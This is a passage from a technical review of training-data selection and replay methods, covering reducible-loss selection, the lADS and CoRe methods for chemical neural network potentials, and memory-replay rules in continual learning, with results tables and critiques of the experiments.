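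This problem did not arise in the experiments, because the data were clean calculations. Eckhoff and Reiher point out that noise in correctly converged calculations is small. Without known errors planted in the data, we can't tell what fraction of wrong structures lADS finds, or how many of the structures it discards are correct. The 0.40% is equally consistent with good data and with a rule that misses many errors. A test like Mindermann and colleagues', with a known fraction of the energies altered, would give both numbers. For the 24 structures from 2023, chemists could also repeat the calculations with stricter settings and see whether the energies change.

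### Subtracting what another model can't fit either

Mindermann and colleagues compare the model in training with a reference model that has trained on separate, held-out data of the same kind. They define an example's reducible loss as

reducible loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model.

The reference model has never trained on the example, so its loss shows how well similar data predict the target. A wrong label is hard to predict from other data, so both models have a high loss on it and the difference between the two losses is small. The table gives invented numbers for four typical cases.

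| Example | Loss, model in training | Loss, reference model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hard but learnable | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Wrong label | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Correct but unlike the other data | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Selection by loss would take the wrong label first. Selection by reducible loss takes the hard but learnable example.

The formula is meant to find the example that would most reduce the loss on the held-out data if the model trained on it. Trying every candidate would take far too long, but by Bayes' rule, the amount by which an example improves the prediction of the held-out data equals the amount by which the held-out data improve the prediction of that example. This amount is the model's current loss on the example minus the loss it would have on the example if it had also learned the held-out data.

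Their method, RHO-LOSS, approximates this by using ordinary training instead of full Bayesian updating, and a reference model that stays fixed and is smaller than the main one. To measure the effect of these approximations, Mindermann and colleagues compared the ranking of examples with that from a version that needs much more computation, an ensemble of five networks trained to convergence after every step. The rank correlation was 0.75 with a single network and fell to 0.51 with all the approximations in place. Small reference models nevertheless sped up training at least as much as large ones.

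The next table shows final test accuracy. All the selection methods trained on a tenth of each candidate batch. The method in the third column samples by gradient norm and then applies correction weights.

| Data | Highest loss | Gradient norm, corrected | Random | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 28% | 84% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 55% | 54% | 61% |
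| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 4% | 48% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Clothing-1M contains over a million clothing photographs from the web, with many natural errors in the labels. RHO-LOSS reached 69% accuracy on this dataset in 2 epochs, while random selection took 30 epochs.

On noisy labels, selecting by gradient norm with correction weights was nearly as accurate as random selection. Without the weights, it reached only 23% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the extra influence that uncorrected selection gives to wrong labels.

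RHO-LOSS had an advantage in the CIFAR tests because its reference model learned from half of the training images, which the other methods never used. Mindermann and colleagues found similar speedups without extra data when they split the training set in half, trained a reference model on each half, and used it to score the other. On Clothing-1M, the other methods trained on the full data set, and the reference model used a tenth of the same images.

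The computation spent scoring candidates reduces the gain. With ten candidates for each example used, the forward passes take about 3.3 times as long as the training step, unless other machines run them in parallel. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS needed 2.7 times less computation than random selection to reach the same accuracy, a much smaller saving than its 18-fold average reduction in training steps.

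*No Train No Gain* (2023) tested RHO-LOSS and Selective-Backprop on BERT, a language model, and counted selection time against a fixed budget. Neither method beat ordinary training on any of three text collections. After 24 hours on web text, the validation loss was 2.10 for ordinary training, 2.16 for RHO-LOSS and 2.18 for Selective-Backprop. When selection time was ignored, so that all three methods made the same number of updates, RHO-LOSS had a slightly lower validation loss than ordinary training (2.19 against 2.21) but scored lower on a set of language tasks (77.2 against 77.8). Mindermann and colleagues had found a large speedup on CoLA, a clean dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatical, where RHO-LOSS reached 75% accuracy in 3 epochs and random selection needed 34. But they were fine-tuning a pretrained model, and they counted epochs, not computing time.

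### Rare examples and new kinds of data

The weakness of reducible loss appears in the last row of the table with invented numbers, where a correct example that resembles nothing else has a high loss under both models, just like a wrong one. Mindermann and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since such examples seldom appear at test time. In one experiment they kept all the images from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and only 6% of those from the other 80. Compared with random selection, selection by loss picked more images from the rare classes and RHO-LOSS picked somewhat fewer.

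A chemist may be running the calculation to study the rare structures. A reference model trained only on earlier families of molecules would also have a high loss on a new family, so RHO-LOSS would treat the new data as unlearnable and skip examples that the main model needs. To avoid this, the reference model would first have to train on part of each new batch. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss (2022)*, which applies reducible loss to experience replay, notes that the reference model becomes more accurate as the held-out set grows, so small batches would give poor estimates.

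Eckhoff and Reiher's procedure already produces something close to a reference model. They train 20 networks for each setting, each on a different random 90% of the data, so any given structure is left out of training for about two of them. Those two networks' errors on the structure could serve as reference losses with almost no extra computation. This would help to separate wrong structures from hard ones that have many neighbours in the data, but a correct structure without neighbours would still be mistaken for a wrong one.

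### Choosing rehearsal examples by reducible loss

When the learner can keep only a small memory buffer, a wrong example takes one of very few places. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Coreset Selection via Reducible Loss in Continual Learning*, use reducible loss to fill the buffer. After each task, they train a reference model on all of the task's data. Starting from an empty selection, they then repeat three steps:

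1. Train a second model on the examples selected so far.
2. For every remaining example, subtract the reference model's loss from the second model's loss.
3. Add the examples with the largest differences to the selection.

A high score means that a model can learn the example from the full data but hasn't learned it from the current selection. In a variant, the reference model also trains on the examples stored from earlier tasks, so that the method avoids choosing new examples that interfere with the old ones.

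The table gives the average accuracy on all tasks after training on the last one, with 100 stored images for MNIST and 200 for the other two data sets.

| How the buffer is filled | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.6% | 37.1% | 13.8% |
| Hardest images | 87.3% | 27.8% | 12.2% |
| Reducible loss | 95.7% | 39.0% | 17.5% |
| Reducible loss, with earlier tasks | 95.6% | 39.8% | 18.5% |

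Storing the hardest images was worse than storing random ones on all three datasets, even though nobody had added wrong labels. The gain from reducible loss is clear on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it is smaller than the variation between runs, and storing random images led to less forgetting (27 points, against 43 for reducible loss and 38 for the variant). The higher average accuracy must therefore come from learning the new tasks better.

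Tong and colleagues also adapted the method to a stream, where the full data of a task are never available at once. The continually trained model acts as the reference, and the score changes the probability that an incoming example enters the buffer. With 500 stored images on CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of plain rehearsal from 21.1% to 22.7%, and that of DER++, which also stores the model's earlier outputs, from 36.0% to 39.8%.

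### Rehearsal when labels are wrong

A wrong example in a buffer does more damage than one in a large archive, because the model trains on it again during every later task. If 10% of a stream's labels are wrong and the learner stores 200 images at random, about 20 of them will have wrong labels.

Tong and colleagues tested their selection method on data with wrong labels, though without a sequence of tasks. They gave between 10% and 40% of the images wrong labels, selected 200 images from 10,000 candidates, and trained a new model on them. The reference model learned from the same faulty labels. As the fraction of wrong labels grew, accuracy fell only slightly with their method but sharply with two others, which had picked many more mislabeled images.

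They measured how well a reference model can separate wrong labels from hard examples on simple data. They sorted the MNIST images, 10% of which had wrong labels, into eight equal groups by the loss of a model trained on all of them. In the group with the highest loss, 79.8% of the labels were wrong, compared with only 0.24% in the next group, so nearly all the wrong labels were in the top eighth. But a fifth of that top group, about 2.5% of all the images, were correctly labeled digits, and discarding the whole group would have removed them too.

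Tong and colleagues acknowledge that reducible loss alone can't separate difficult examples from wrong ones. They argue that selecting in rounds helps, because a wrong image that gets selected makes the second model worse on correct images, which then score higher in the next round.

They train the reference model on all the examples it scores, whereas in most of Mindermann and colleagues' tests the reference model had not trained on those examples. A large network that trains for long enough can memorise wrong labels. Its loss on them would then be low, which would make their reducible loss high. On clean CIFAR-10 images, training the reference model for longer improved the selection, and accuracy rose from 33.0% after 20 epochs to 38.7% after 100. The best training time for clean data could therefore be too long for noisy data.

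Some methods deal with wrong labels in the stream itself. An early one is self-purified replay, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021. It first learns from the images without their labels, and it keeps a separate buffer for examples whose labels pass a filter. Tong and colleagues tested it on 20 successive CIFAR-100 tasks with 100 stored images. It reached 59.6%, compared with 59.0% for random storage and 62.1% for reducible loss. However, the labels in that test were clean, so the filter had little to remove.

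## What the combined method achieved on a growing stream of chemical data

Eckhoff and Reiher tested in two studies whether the rules for drawing, retiring and excluding examples leave a network accurate on both old and new data. In 2023 they added new data to a training run once, and in 2025 they did so fifteen times. In both studies, lADS chose the training data and their optimizer, CoRe, updated the weights, so most of the results reflect the two methods combined.

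### One late addition

The 2023 data contain 8,600 structures with ten chemical elements, describing 42 reactions in which one chemical group replaces another on a carbon atom. Each network trained on a random 90% of the structures. Eckhoff and Reiher first compared lADS with randomly drawn subsamples when all the data were available from the start, using CoRe for both. With lADS, the error of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten networks, was 31% lower for energies and 48% lower for forces. The errors with lADS were 2.6 meV/atom and 64 meV/Å, so those with random selection must have been near 3.8 meV/atom and 123 meV/Å.

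These are mostly errors on training data, because about nine of the ten networks had trained on each structure. lADS also had an advantage with the other optimizers tested, so the advantage is unlikely to be specific to CoRe.

They then withheld part of the data until late in training and added it all in one step.

| Test | Ensemble error, energy (meV/atom) | Ensemble error, forces (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
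| 8,600 structures, all from the start | 2.6 | 64 |
| 50–80% of training data late, in random order | 2.6 | 68 |
| 50–80% of training data late, in blocks of reaction types | 3.1 | 78 |
| 21,151 structures, all from the start | 4.3 | 121 |
| 8,600 structures, with 12,551 distorted ones added halfway | 4.5 | 122 |

The random-order test is easy because the late structures are of the same kinds as the early ones, so learning them doesn't interfere with what the network has already learned. The result mainly shows that a network can start training on a fifth of the data and catch up.

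To form the blocks, Eckhoff and Reiher sorted the reactions by their central carbon atom. When they withheld half the data or more, the network first trained only on reactions at a small methyl group and saw the bulkier tert-butyl group later. Errors were then about 21% higher than when all the data was available from the start. When they withheld less than half, the network had already trained on some tert-butyl reactions, and adding the remaining data late barely reduced accuracy. The kind of chemistry that arrived late therefore mattered more than the amount. Part of the 21% may come from shorter training, since the late-data runs lasted 1,500 steps and the run in the first row lasted 2,000.

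The last test added distorted copies of the methyl structures, made by moving every atom a random distance of up to 0.15 Å. Networks trained on the original structures for 1,250 steps and then on all the data for another 1,250 had test errors of 7.8 meV/atom for energy and 205 meV/Å for forces, compared with 6.8 and 182 for networks trained on all the data for 2,500 steps. Adding the data late raised the errors of single networks by about 13%, but the two groups' ensembles had almost equal errors.

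A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each network's squared error is the sum of a part that all ten share and a part that varies independently between networks. Averaging ten networks leaves the first part alone and divides the second by ten. Solving for the two parts, with training and test errors mixed in the ratio 9 to 1, gives these energy errors:

| | Shared part (meV/atom) | Independent part (meV/atom) |
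|---|---|---|
| All data from the start | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Distorted structures added halfway | 4.1 | 5.6 |

Nearly all the extra error comes from variation between networks, which averaging mostly removes. In the block test, a gap remained after averaging, so the networks must have shared some of that error.

None of these figures separates old structures from new ones. The ensemble error of 4.5 meV/atom covers all 21,151 structures, including the distorted ones, which are harder to fit, so we can't tell from it whether the networks got worse on the original 8,600.

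### Sixteen parts of a reaction network

Eckhoff and Reiher's 2025 study does separate old data from new. They used a program that searches for chemical reactions by calculation. It first looked for reactions between hydrogen cyanide (HCN) and water, then did the same with the products, building a network of 719 compounds and 1,230 reactions. They saved a sample of about 225,000 structures from the search and split it into 16 equal parts in the order of the search. The first part covers reactions between HCN and water, and the last parts cover larger and more complex molecules.

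To show that this stream causes forgetting, Eckhoff and Reiher trained networks on each new part alone, with no rehearsal, no lADS and no protection of old weights. The networks were always accurate on the part they had just trained on. Their error on the first part was highest after they had trained on the last one, when it was about as large as the error that networks trained only on the first part made on the sixteenth. By then, the networks predicted the early chemistry about as badly as if they had never trained on it.

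With lADS and CoRe, by contrast, the energy error on the first part barely changed through the fifteen later additions, while the force error rose slightly. Forgetting may not explain that increase, because the force error also rose on newly added parts. Eckhoff and Reiher suspect that the network was short of capacity. We could test this by training a network of the same size on all 16 parts at once. If its force error on the first part were as high, the cause would be capacity.

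### Continuing against starting again

Eckhoff and Reiher also compared continued training with training from scratch. At each stage, both kinds of network took 1,000 steps, and each step used a thirtieth of all the training data accumulated so far. The continued networks were consistently and clearly more accurate.

The paper calls this a comparison at "equal effective cost" because it leaves out the old network's earlier training. If we count that training, the continued network has by the end processed 8.5 times as many structures as one trained from scratch at the last stage (136 parts' worth of data against 16).

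This is still a fair comparison for chemists who have to update a potential after every part of the data and would otherwise throw the old one away. It shows that the old weights are a useful starting point. It provides little evidence about lADS, because lADS selected the data for both kinds of network.

The run needed 26.7 million force calculations with the full method's shrinking subsample, compared with about 57.5 million if it had used a thirtieth of all the data at every step.

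A third comparison gave every run the same amount of computation, 16,000 steps of 750 structures, or 12 million structure evaluations. The runs differed only in whether the data arrived in 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 parts. Final test errors were lowest when all the data was available from the start, and they rose slightly with the number of parts. The test error jumped whenever a new part arrived, because the test set then contained unfamiliar structures, but it recovered within a small number of steps. Later jumps were smaller because each new part was a smaller fraction of the data so far.

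Training on a stream reduces accuracy slightly. Single networks that had all the data from the start reached test errors of 3.6 meV/atom and 108 meV/Å. The full method on 16 parts reached 3.29 meV/atom and 110.2 meV/Å, apparently with more than twice as much computation.

### The final errors against the targets

The final ensemble had errors of 2.01 meV/atom for energies and 75.9 meV/Å for forces, measured on all the data, which met the targets of 3.614 meV/atom and 100 meV/Å. These numbers are the same in Eckhoff and Reiher's preprint of April 2025 and in the journal version of September. The journal version leaves out a comparison with ready-made universal potentials and adds the control without rehearsal.

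As in 2023, the ensemble figures include structures that most of the networks had trained on. Errors on unseen structures are available only for single networks, whose energy error (3.29) met the target but whose force error (110.2) did not. Eckhoff and Reiher argue that an ensemble is generally more accurate than its members, so its force error on unseen structures should be low enough. This is plausible, because the ensemble's force error only needs to be 9% lower than a single network's, and in 2023 averaging cut the force error by about a third, although mostly on training data.

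Many structures have errors above the target even when the average error meets it. If energy errors followed a bell curve, about 7% of structures would have an error above 3.614 meV/atom with the ensemble, and about 27% with a single network. Real error distributions usually have more extreme values than a bell curve, and a reaction search may well depend on the unusual structures.

The result also depends on training the networks on the difference between the density functional energies and those from a faster approximate method. When Eckhoff and Reiher trained on the density functional energies directly, both errors were about twice as large. The energy error would then be around 4 meV/atom, and the ensemble would miss the target.

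### How CoRe freezes weights

Besides choosing data, Eckhoff and Reiher protect old learning through the optimizer. CoRe gives each weight an importance score, which estimates how much recent changes to that weight have reduced the loss. For a small step, a weight's contribution to the fall in loss is the gradient times the size of the step. CoRe uses a running average of the gradient and updates the score as follows:

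new score = 0.996 · old score + 0.004 · averaged gradient · step.

After the first 250 updates, each CoRe update leaves the 2.5% of weights with the highest scores in each layer unchanged. The first layer of the 2025 network has 15,795 weights for each chemical element, so about 395 of them stay fixed in any one update. Fixing the most important weights is meant to preserve what the network has learned while the others adapt.

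Weights stay frozen only briefly. A frozen weight takes no steps, so nothing adds to its score, which shrinks by 0.4% per update. After 26 updates the score is 10% lower, and another weight may well have overtaken it. The scores mostly reflect the last few hundred updates, while training on each new part of the stream takes 2,000. Soon after a part arrives, the scores depend on what is useful for the current mix of data and retain almost no information about the earlier parts. Freezing may therefore help mainly by making training steadier.

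Tests on fixed data support this interpretation. Eckhoff and Reiher (2024), in *CoRe Optimizer*, reused the 8,600 structures from 2023, with all of them available from the start and lADS again selecting the data.

| Optimizer settings | Test error, energy (meV/atom) | Test error, forces (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 settings, 1% frozen | 4.5 ± 0.6 | 116 ± 4 |
| New general settings, 10% frozen | 4.1 ± 0.7 | 90 ± 5 |
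| 2.5% frozen, with step sizes that shrink faster | 3.4 ± 0.4 | 92 ± 4 |

Force errors fell by more than a fifth with no change in the selection method. Other settings changed along with the frozen fraction, but Eckhoff and Reiher report that freezing alone gave a large improvement and smoother training. No new kinds of data arrived during these runs, so there were no earlier tasks to protect from forgetting.

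The improvement was about as large when random selection replaced lADS, so freezing is useful for these potentials whether or not lADS selects the data. But freezing reduced final accuracy on image classification and helped only marginally on a few other standard tasks.

### Two changes in one comparison

The main evidence for the combined method on a stream is a comparison of two groups of networks over the 16 parts. One group used lADS with 2.5% of the weights frozen, and the other used random selection with none frozen. Both processed 750 structures per step. Eckhoff and Reiher report that the first group's final accuracy was 78% better for energies and 40% better for forces.

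The wording is unclear about how much the energy error improved. If the error fell by 78%, random selection had about 4.5 times the error of lADS. If random selection's error was 78% larger, it had 1.78 times the error of lADS. In both cases, lADS with freezing was clearly better.

We can't tell how much of the gain comes from each of the two changes. Eckhoff and Reiher trained networks in only two of the four possible combinations:

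| | No weights frozen | 2.5% of weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | tested | not reported |
| lADS | not reported | tested |

Testing the two missing combinations, lADS without freezing and random selection with freezing, would separate the effect of selection from the effect of freezing. If lADS without freezing were almost as good as the full method, selection would account for most of the improvement. If random selection with freezing were almost as good, most of the selection machinery, with its selection factors, counters and thresholds, would be unnecessary.

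The 2024 results make it likely that freezing contributes something. The networks with random selection often had sudden large errors that followed no pattern, which also suggests this. Random subsamples don't obviously cause such jumps, but an unsteady optimizer does, and freezing is known to steady this optimizer.

The selection probably also contributes a good deal, because uniform random selection works badly on a stream. Each part has about 12,700 training structures. When the sixteenth part arrives, it makes up a sixteenth of the data, so a random subsample of 750 contains about 47 new structures. Over 1,000 steps, the network trains on each new structure fewer than four times. By then it has trained on each structure from the first part about 200 times. Cho and colleagues observed the same dilution with images.

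When all the data was available from the start, the same two changes together lowered the energy test error from 4.8 to 3.6 meV/atom (25%) and the force test error from 120 to 108 meV/Å (10%). The benefit was much larger on the stream, which fits the explanation that uniform selection neglects the newest data there.

But a much simpler rule would also fix the dilution. If half of each subsample came from the newest part and half from a random draw of older structures, the network would train on each new structure about 30 times. Verwimp and colleagues used this even split in their image experiments, but Eckhoff and Reiher did not report a run with a fixed mix. A fair test would use the even split with frozen weights. If it performed nearly as well as lADS, the losses would matter less than giving new data enough places in each subsample.

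The 2023 comparison is cleaner, since both sides used the CoRe optimizer and the data were available from the start. In that comparison, lADS lowered the ensemble's force error by 48%, while selection and freezing together achieved a 10% reduction on fixed data in 2025. The two reductions are not directly comparable, because the 2023 error is mostly on training structures and the 2025 error is a test error of single networks. The optimizer had also improved by 2025, which may have left less room for selection to reduce the error.

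### Which runs and which test structures count

For every setting, Eckhoff and Reiher trained 20 networks and kept the best ten. In 2025 they ranked the networks by test error and then reported the test errors of those ten, which makes the reported errors too low. The bias seems small for the final result. The energy errors of the ten chosen networks averaged 3.29 meV/atom, with a standard deviation of 0.10 meV/atom. If all 20 errors followed a bell curve and the ranking depended on energy alone, the average over all 20 would be about 3.4 meV/atom.

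Random selection produced more networks with large errors than lADS did, so discarding the worst ten of each method's twenty runs probably helped random selection more. In that respect, the published comparison may understate the advantage of the combined method. A user would also have to train the discarded networks, which doubles the computation.

A bigger problem is how the test structures are chosen. They are drawn at random, and many structures come from successive points along the same reaction path, so a test structure will often lie between two similar training structures. The test errors therefore measure how well the networks predict structures similar to those they trained on. Holding out whole reactions would test them on reactions less like the training data. There is some evidence on this from the parts of the data that a network had not yet trained on, where errors were higher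 and grew with distance from the last part it had trained on.

### A recorded stream and a fixed network

The search that produced the stream ran entirely on density functional theory, and Eckhoff and Reiher fed the saved structures to the networks afterwards. In the intended use, the potential would guide the search, and chemists would calculate new training data where its predictions were uncertain. The networks' mistakes, including any caused by forgetting, would then affect which structures the search found and could lead it in the wrong direction.

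Such a search needs a reliable warning of large errors, and the standard method is to measure how much the ten networks disagree. In 2023, Eckhoff and Reiher checked this on 1,062 new structures of one reaction, in which bromide replaces the chlorine in chloromethane. When the estimated energy uncertainty was at most 10 meV/atom, the true error was no larger than the estimate for 98.6% of the structures. When the estimate was higher, this fell to 66%. A low estimate is therefore a good sign that the ensemble is accurate, while a high one can flag a large error but doesn't measure it well. But the training data already included a sparser sample of this reaction, so the check is weak evidence of how well the estimates work on unfamiliar chemistry.

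The network also kept the same size throughout, with four hidden layers and roughly 87,000 weights for each chemical element. A network that suits 16 parts may be too large for the first part and too small for a hundred. Eckhoff and Reiher expect that longer streams will need networks that grow and shrink during training, but they have not tested this with lADS. The 2025 stream also contained only hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen throughout. The 2023 block test, where some elements appeared late, had produced larger errors.

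All these results come from the two researchers who designed lADS and CoRe, wrote the software and generated the data. The only other selection rule they tested was random selection, so we don't know how lADS would compare with RHO-LOSS, InfoBatch or prioritized replay on the same stream. They have published the data and software, so another group could test the missing combinations of selection and freezing on the same 16 parts.

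## Which old examples to replay from a small memory

lADS can draw on every old structure that it has not retired, because all the data stay on disk. Some learners have no such archive. A phone has little room for old data, and privacy rules may forbid keeping it. In the strictest setting, the learner trains on each new example once, keeps a memory buffer of a few hundred or a few thousand old ones, and loses the rest for good. It then has to decide what to keep as well as what to train on.

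### Storing and drawing

The standard method is experience replay. A small batch of new examples arrives, the learner draws a batch of old ones from the buffer, takes a gradient step on both, and then updates the buffer. Krutsylo (2025), in *Non-Uniform Memory Sampling in Experience Replay*, writes the loss for such a step as

L = L_new + λ · L_replay,

where L_new is the loss on the new batch, L_replay is the mean loss on the old batch and λ sets the weight of the old examples. With λ = 1, old and new examples count equally, as if the old ones filled half of a training subsample. With λ = 2, they count as if they filled two thirds of it, which is the cap on the rehearsal share in lADS. *TypiCore* (2026) weights the two losses by λ and 1 − λ instead, which can give the same balance with a step of a different length.

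Replay from a small memory needs a storage rule, which decides which examples enter the buffer and which ones they replace, and a drawing rule, which decides which stored examples are used in each training step. An example that the storage rule discards is lost, whereas one that the drawing rule skips can still be drawn later.

The usual storage rule is reservoir sampling. If the buffer has B places, the first B examples all enter. After that, the t-th example of the stream enters with probability B/t and replaces a stored example picked at random. Every example seen so far then has the same chance, B/t, of being in the buffer. This follows by induction. If each earlier example was in the buffer with probability B/(t − 1) before the t-th one arrived, the new example replaces any particular stored example with probability B/t · 1/B = 1/t, so each earlier example is still there with probability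 B/(t − 1) · (t − 1)/t = B/t. The method doesn't require the stream's length or the task boundaries.

The buffer's make-up still varies by chance. Brignac, Lobo and Mahalanobis (2023), in *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning*, found that after five equal tasks, a 200-place reservoir held 47, 38, 32, 44 and 39 images from the first to the last task. Each count should average 40 with a standard deviation of almost 6, so these differences are normal chance variation, though the researchers saw a bias toward early tasks. A more predictable problem is that a fixed buffer holds fewer examples per task as tasks accumulate, as *SLE-FNO* (2026) notes. A buffer of 500 examples has room for 100 from each of 5 tasks, but only 10 from each of 50.

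### Why uniform drawing is hard to beat

Most replay methods draw uniformly from the buffer. This works for a small buffer because the model trains on each stored image many times. Suppose a stream of 48,750 images arrives ten at a time, and at each step the model trains on those ten plus ten drawn from the buffer. Over the whole stream, it draws from the buffer 48,750 times. If the buffer held the same 500 images throughout, the model would train on each about 100 times. A different drawing rule could repeat some images more than others, but the model would still see all of them often.

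Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, argue that uniform sampling reaches the best accuracy a small buffer allows if training lasts long enough, and that the choice of examples matters more when the buffer is large and the number of steps is limited. They add that a more elaborate selection rule takes time to compute, which the learner could use for additional updates on uniformly sampled examples.

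Early comparisons support this caution. Shim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Online Class-Incremental Continual Learning with Adversarial Shapley Value*, trained an image network on CIFAR-100 as a stream of ten tasks, with 5,000 stored images. Reservoir storage with uniform drawing reached 20.1% accuracy. A well-known alternative rule for choosing which stored examples to replay reached 21.2%, and a well-known rule for choosing which examples to store reached only 15.9%.

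### Replaying what the new data would damage

The alternative drawing rule in that comparison was maximally interfered retrieval (MIR). Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, reasoned that a step on new data harms some old examples, leaves others alone and even helps a few, so replaying the last two kinds wastes time. MIR looks ahead to find the first kind:

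1. Take a trial gradient step on the new batch alone, and keep the old weights as well.
2. Pick a random set of candidates from the buffer, 50 in most of the experiments.
3. Compute each candidate's loss with the old weights and with the trial weights.
4. Choose the ten candidates whose loss rises most.
5. Go back to the old weights and take the real step on the new batch and these ten together.

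A variant of MIR subtracts the candidate's lowest past loss instead of its current loss when the past loss is lower. This also catches examples that the model forgot some time ago.

The two-weight model from the first section shows how this differs from selection by loss. It has weights (0.5, 0.5) after learning example A. The new example, B, has input (1, 0) and target 0, and a trial step that fits B exactly moves the weights to (0, 0.5). Suppose the buffer holds A and two other examples that are consistent with it.

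| Stored example | Loss before trial step | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: input (1, 1), target 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Input (0, 1), target 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Input (2, 0), target 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Sampling in proportion to loss would pick the third example 80% of the time, although the step on B fits that example anyway. It would never pick A, the only example at risk of being forgotten, whereas MIR would.

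MIR did better than uniform sampling in the 2019 tests, where a small image network learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks in a single pass over the data.

| Stored images per class | Uniform drawing | MIR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.5% | 29.8% |
| 50 | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| 100 | 41.3% | 47.6% |

If the backward pass again takes twice as long as the forward pass, an ordinary step on 20 examples takes as long as 60 single-example forward passes. MIR's look-ahead adds 100 more, so its step takes at least as long as 160. Uniform drawing could use the extra time for more updates, but with five updates per batch and 100 stored images per class, its accuracy rose only to 42.4%, still below MIR's with one update.

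Later results were less favourable to MIR. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, Shim and colleagues measured 32.2% accuracy for uniform drawing and 35.6% for MIR, about half the original gain. On Mini-Imagenet, MIR did slightly worse than uniform drawing at all three buffer sizes. Shim and colleagues suggest that the images with the largest rises in loss tend to resemble one another, so a batch of them is partly redundant. In the original test on 20 tasks from Mini-Imagenet, MIR lowered forgetting from 23.5 to 18.0 points but raised accuracy only from 24.7% to 25.2%, so the model must have learned the new tasks less well.

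### Scoring by Shapley value

Shim and colleagues designed their drawing rule, ASER, to avoid this redundancy by choosing stored images that are near the new ones but also representative of their own class. ASER uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly. Each player's share is the amount the team gains when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. If the players are training examples and the winnings are accuracy, the value measures how much each example contributes to accuracy.

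Calculating an example's Shapley value for a neural network would mean training the network on every possible subset of the data. Shim and colleagues instead use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by its closest neighbours in the network's internal features. For such a classifier, an exact formula gives this value from a sorted list of distances.

Suppose the image to classify is a dog, and the nearest of three stored images is a cat and the other two are dogs. The classifier copies the label of the nearest image available. Adding the cat first doesn't change the score, because the classifier has no right answer yet. Adding it second or third turns a right answer into a wrong one, so its value, averaged over all orders, is −2/3. Each dog helps only if it is added first, so its value is 1/3. The three values sum to zero, which is the score of a classifier that has all three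 images and gets the dog wrong.

ASER computes these values twice for each candidate, first for classifying a class-balanced sample of stored images and then for classifying the new batch. In the better of two versions, a candidate's score is its average value for the stored images minus its average value for the new ones. The score is highest for an image that is typical enough to support its own class and close enough to a new class to cause confusion.

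With 1,000 stored images, ASER raised accuracy from 11.2% to 14.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 8.7% to 12.2% on Mini-Imagenet. With 5,000 images, the gains were less than two points. Forgetting on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 images was 45.0 points with either method, so the gain there came from learning the new tasks better. All these accuracies are very low. The same network reached 47.4% on CIFAR-100 after five ordinary passes over shuffled data.

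### Starting with typical examples

MIR and ASER both favour old examples that conflict with the new ones. The GRASP rule of Harun and colleagues starts from the easiest old examples and moves gradually to harder ones. It measures how typical an image is by its distance from the average of its class in the network's internal features, and it works in sessions:

1. Compute the average feature vector of each class and every stored image's distance from it.
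2. Go through the classes in turn and draw one image from each, with a probability inversely proportional to its distance.
3. Add the largest distance in the class to the distance of the image just drawn, which makes a repeat unlikely.
4. Continue until there are enough images for the session, and then train on them in the order drawn.

Suppose a class has three images at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%. If the rule draws the first, its distance becomes 0.5 and the probabilities change to 21%, 53% and 26%. If it then draws the second, that image's distance rises to 0.7, and the third image, the least typical at the start, becomes the most likely at 42%.

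Harun and colleagues compared GRASP with many other rules on 300 classes of ImageNet. The network learned 100 classes first, then the other 200 in groups of 50. Every rule used the same total number of training updates. The learner could keep everything in the first column and had limited memory in the second.

| Drawing rule | Accuracy, all data kept | Accuracy, limited memory | Training time (hours) |
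|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 72.3% | 68.2% | 0.30 |
| Uniform within each class | 72.6% | 68.1% | 0.32 |
| Highest loss | 68.9% | 64.6% | 0.41 |
| Farthest from class average | 71.9% | 67.6% | 0.33 |
| Closest to class average | 72.0% | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| MIR | 71.4% | 67.9% | 1.74 |
| ASER | 69.1% | 66.1% | 5.91 |
| GRASP | 73.7% | 69.1% | 0.33 |

MIR and ASER took much longer than uniform sampling and were less accurate. GRASP was about one point more accurate than uniform sampling and took almost no extra time. On the full 1,000 classes, it matched the accuracy of class-balanced uniform sampling with 40% fewer updates.

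Harun and colleagues explain the gain by showing that the network's internal features for old images changed less with GRASP than with the other rules. But preventing forgetting may not be the main benefit, because GRASP helped just as much when there was little to forget. With limited memory on the 1,000 classes, it raised final accuracy from 60.4% to 61.8% when new classes arrived in groups, and from 61.5% to 63.2% when images came from randomly sampled classes, which causes little forgetting. GRASP is therefore probably a good way to order examples when training time is short.

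### Fifty random weightings

The results so far don't settle how much a better rule for choosing which examples to replay could help. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing continual-learning methods, lists smarter sampling from the buffer as one of the field's two main needs. Krutsylo proposed no rule but tried to show that there is room for improvement.

He trained a network on a stream of five two-class tasks, using reservoir storage. For each buffer size, he ran one trial with uniform drawing and 50 in which each place in the buffer was drawn according to a random weight fixed at the start. The buffer's contents were identical in all 51 trials. He repeated this with five random seeds and compared uniform drawing with the best of the 50 weightings. On CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, the best weighting reached 45.94% accuracy, against 41.26% for uniform drawing.

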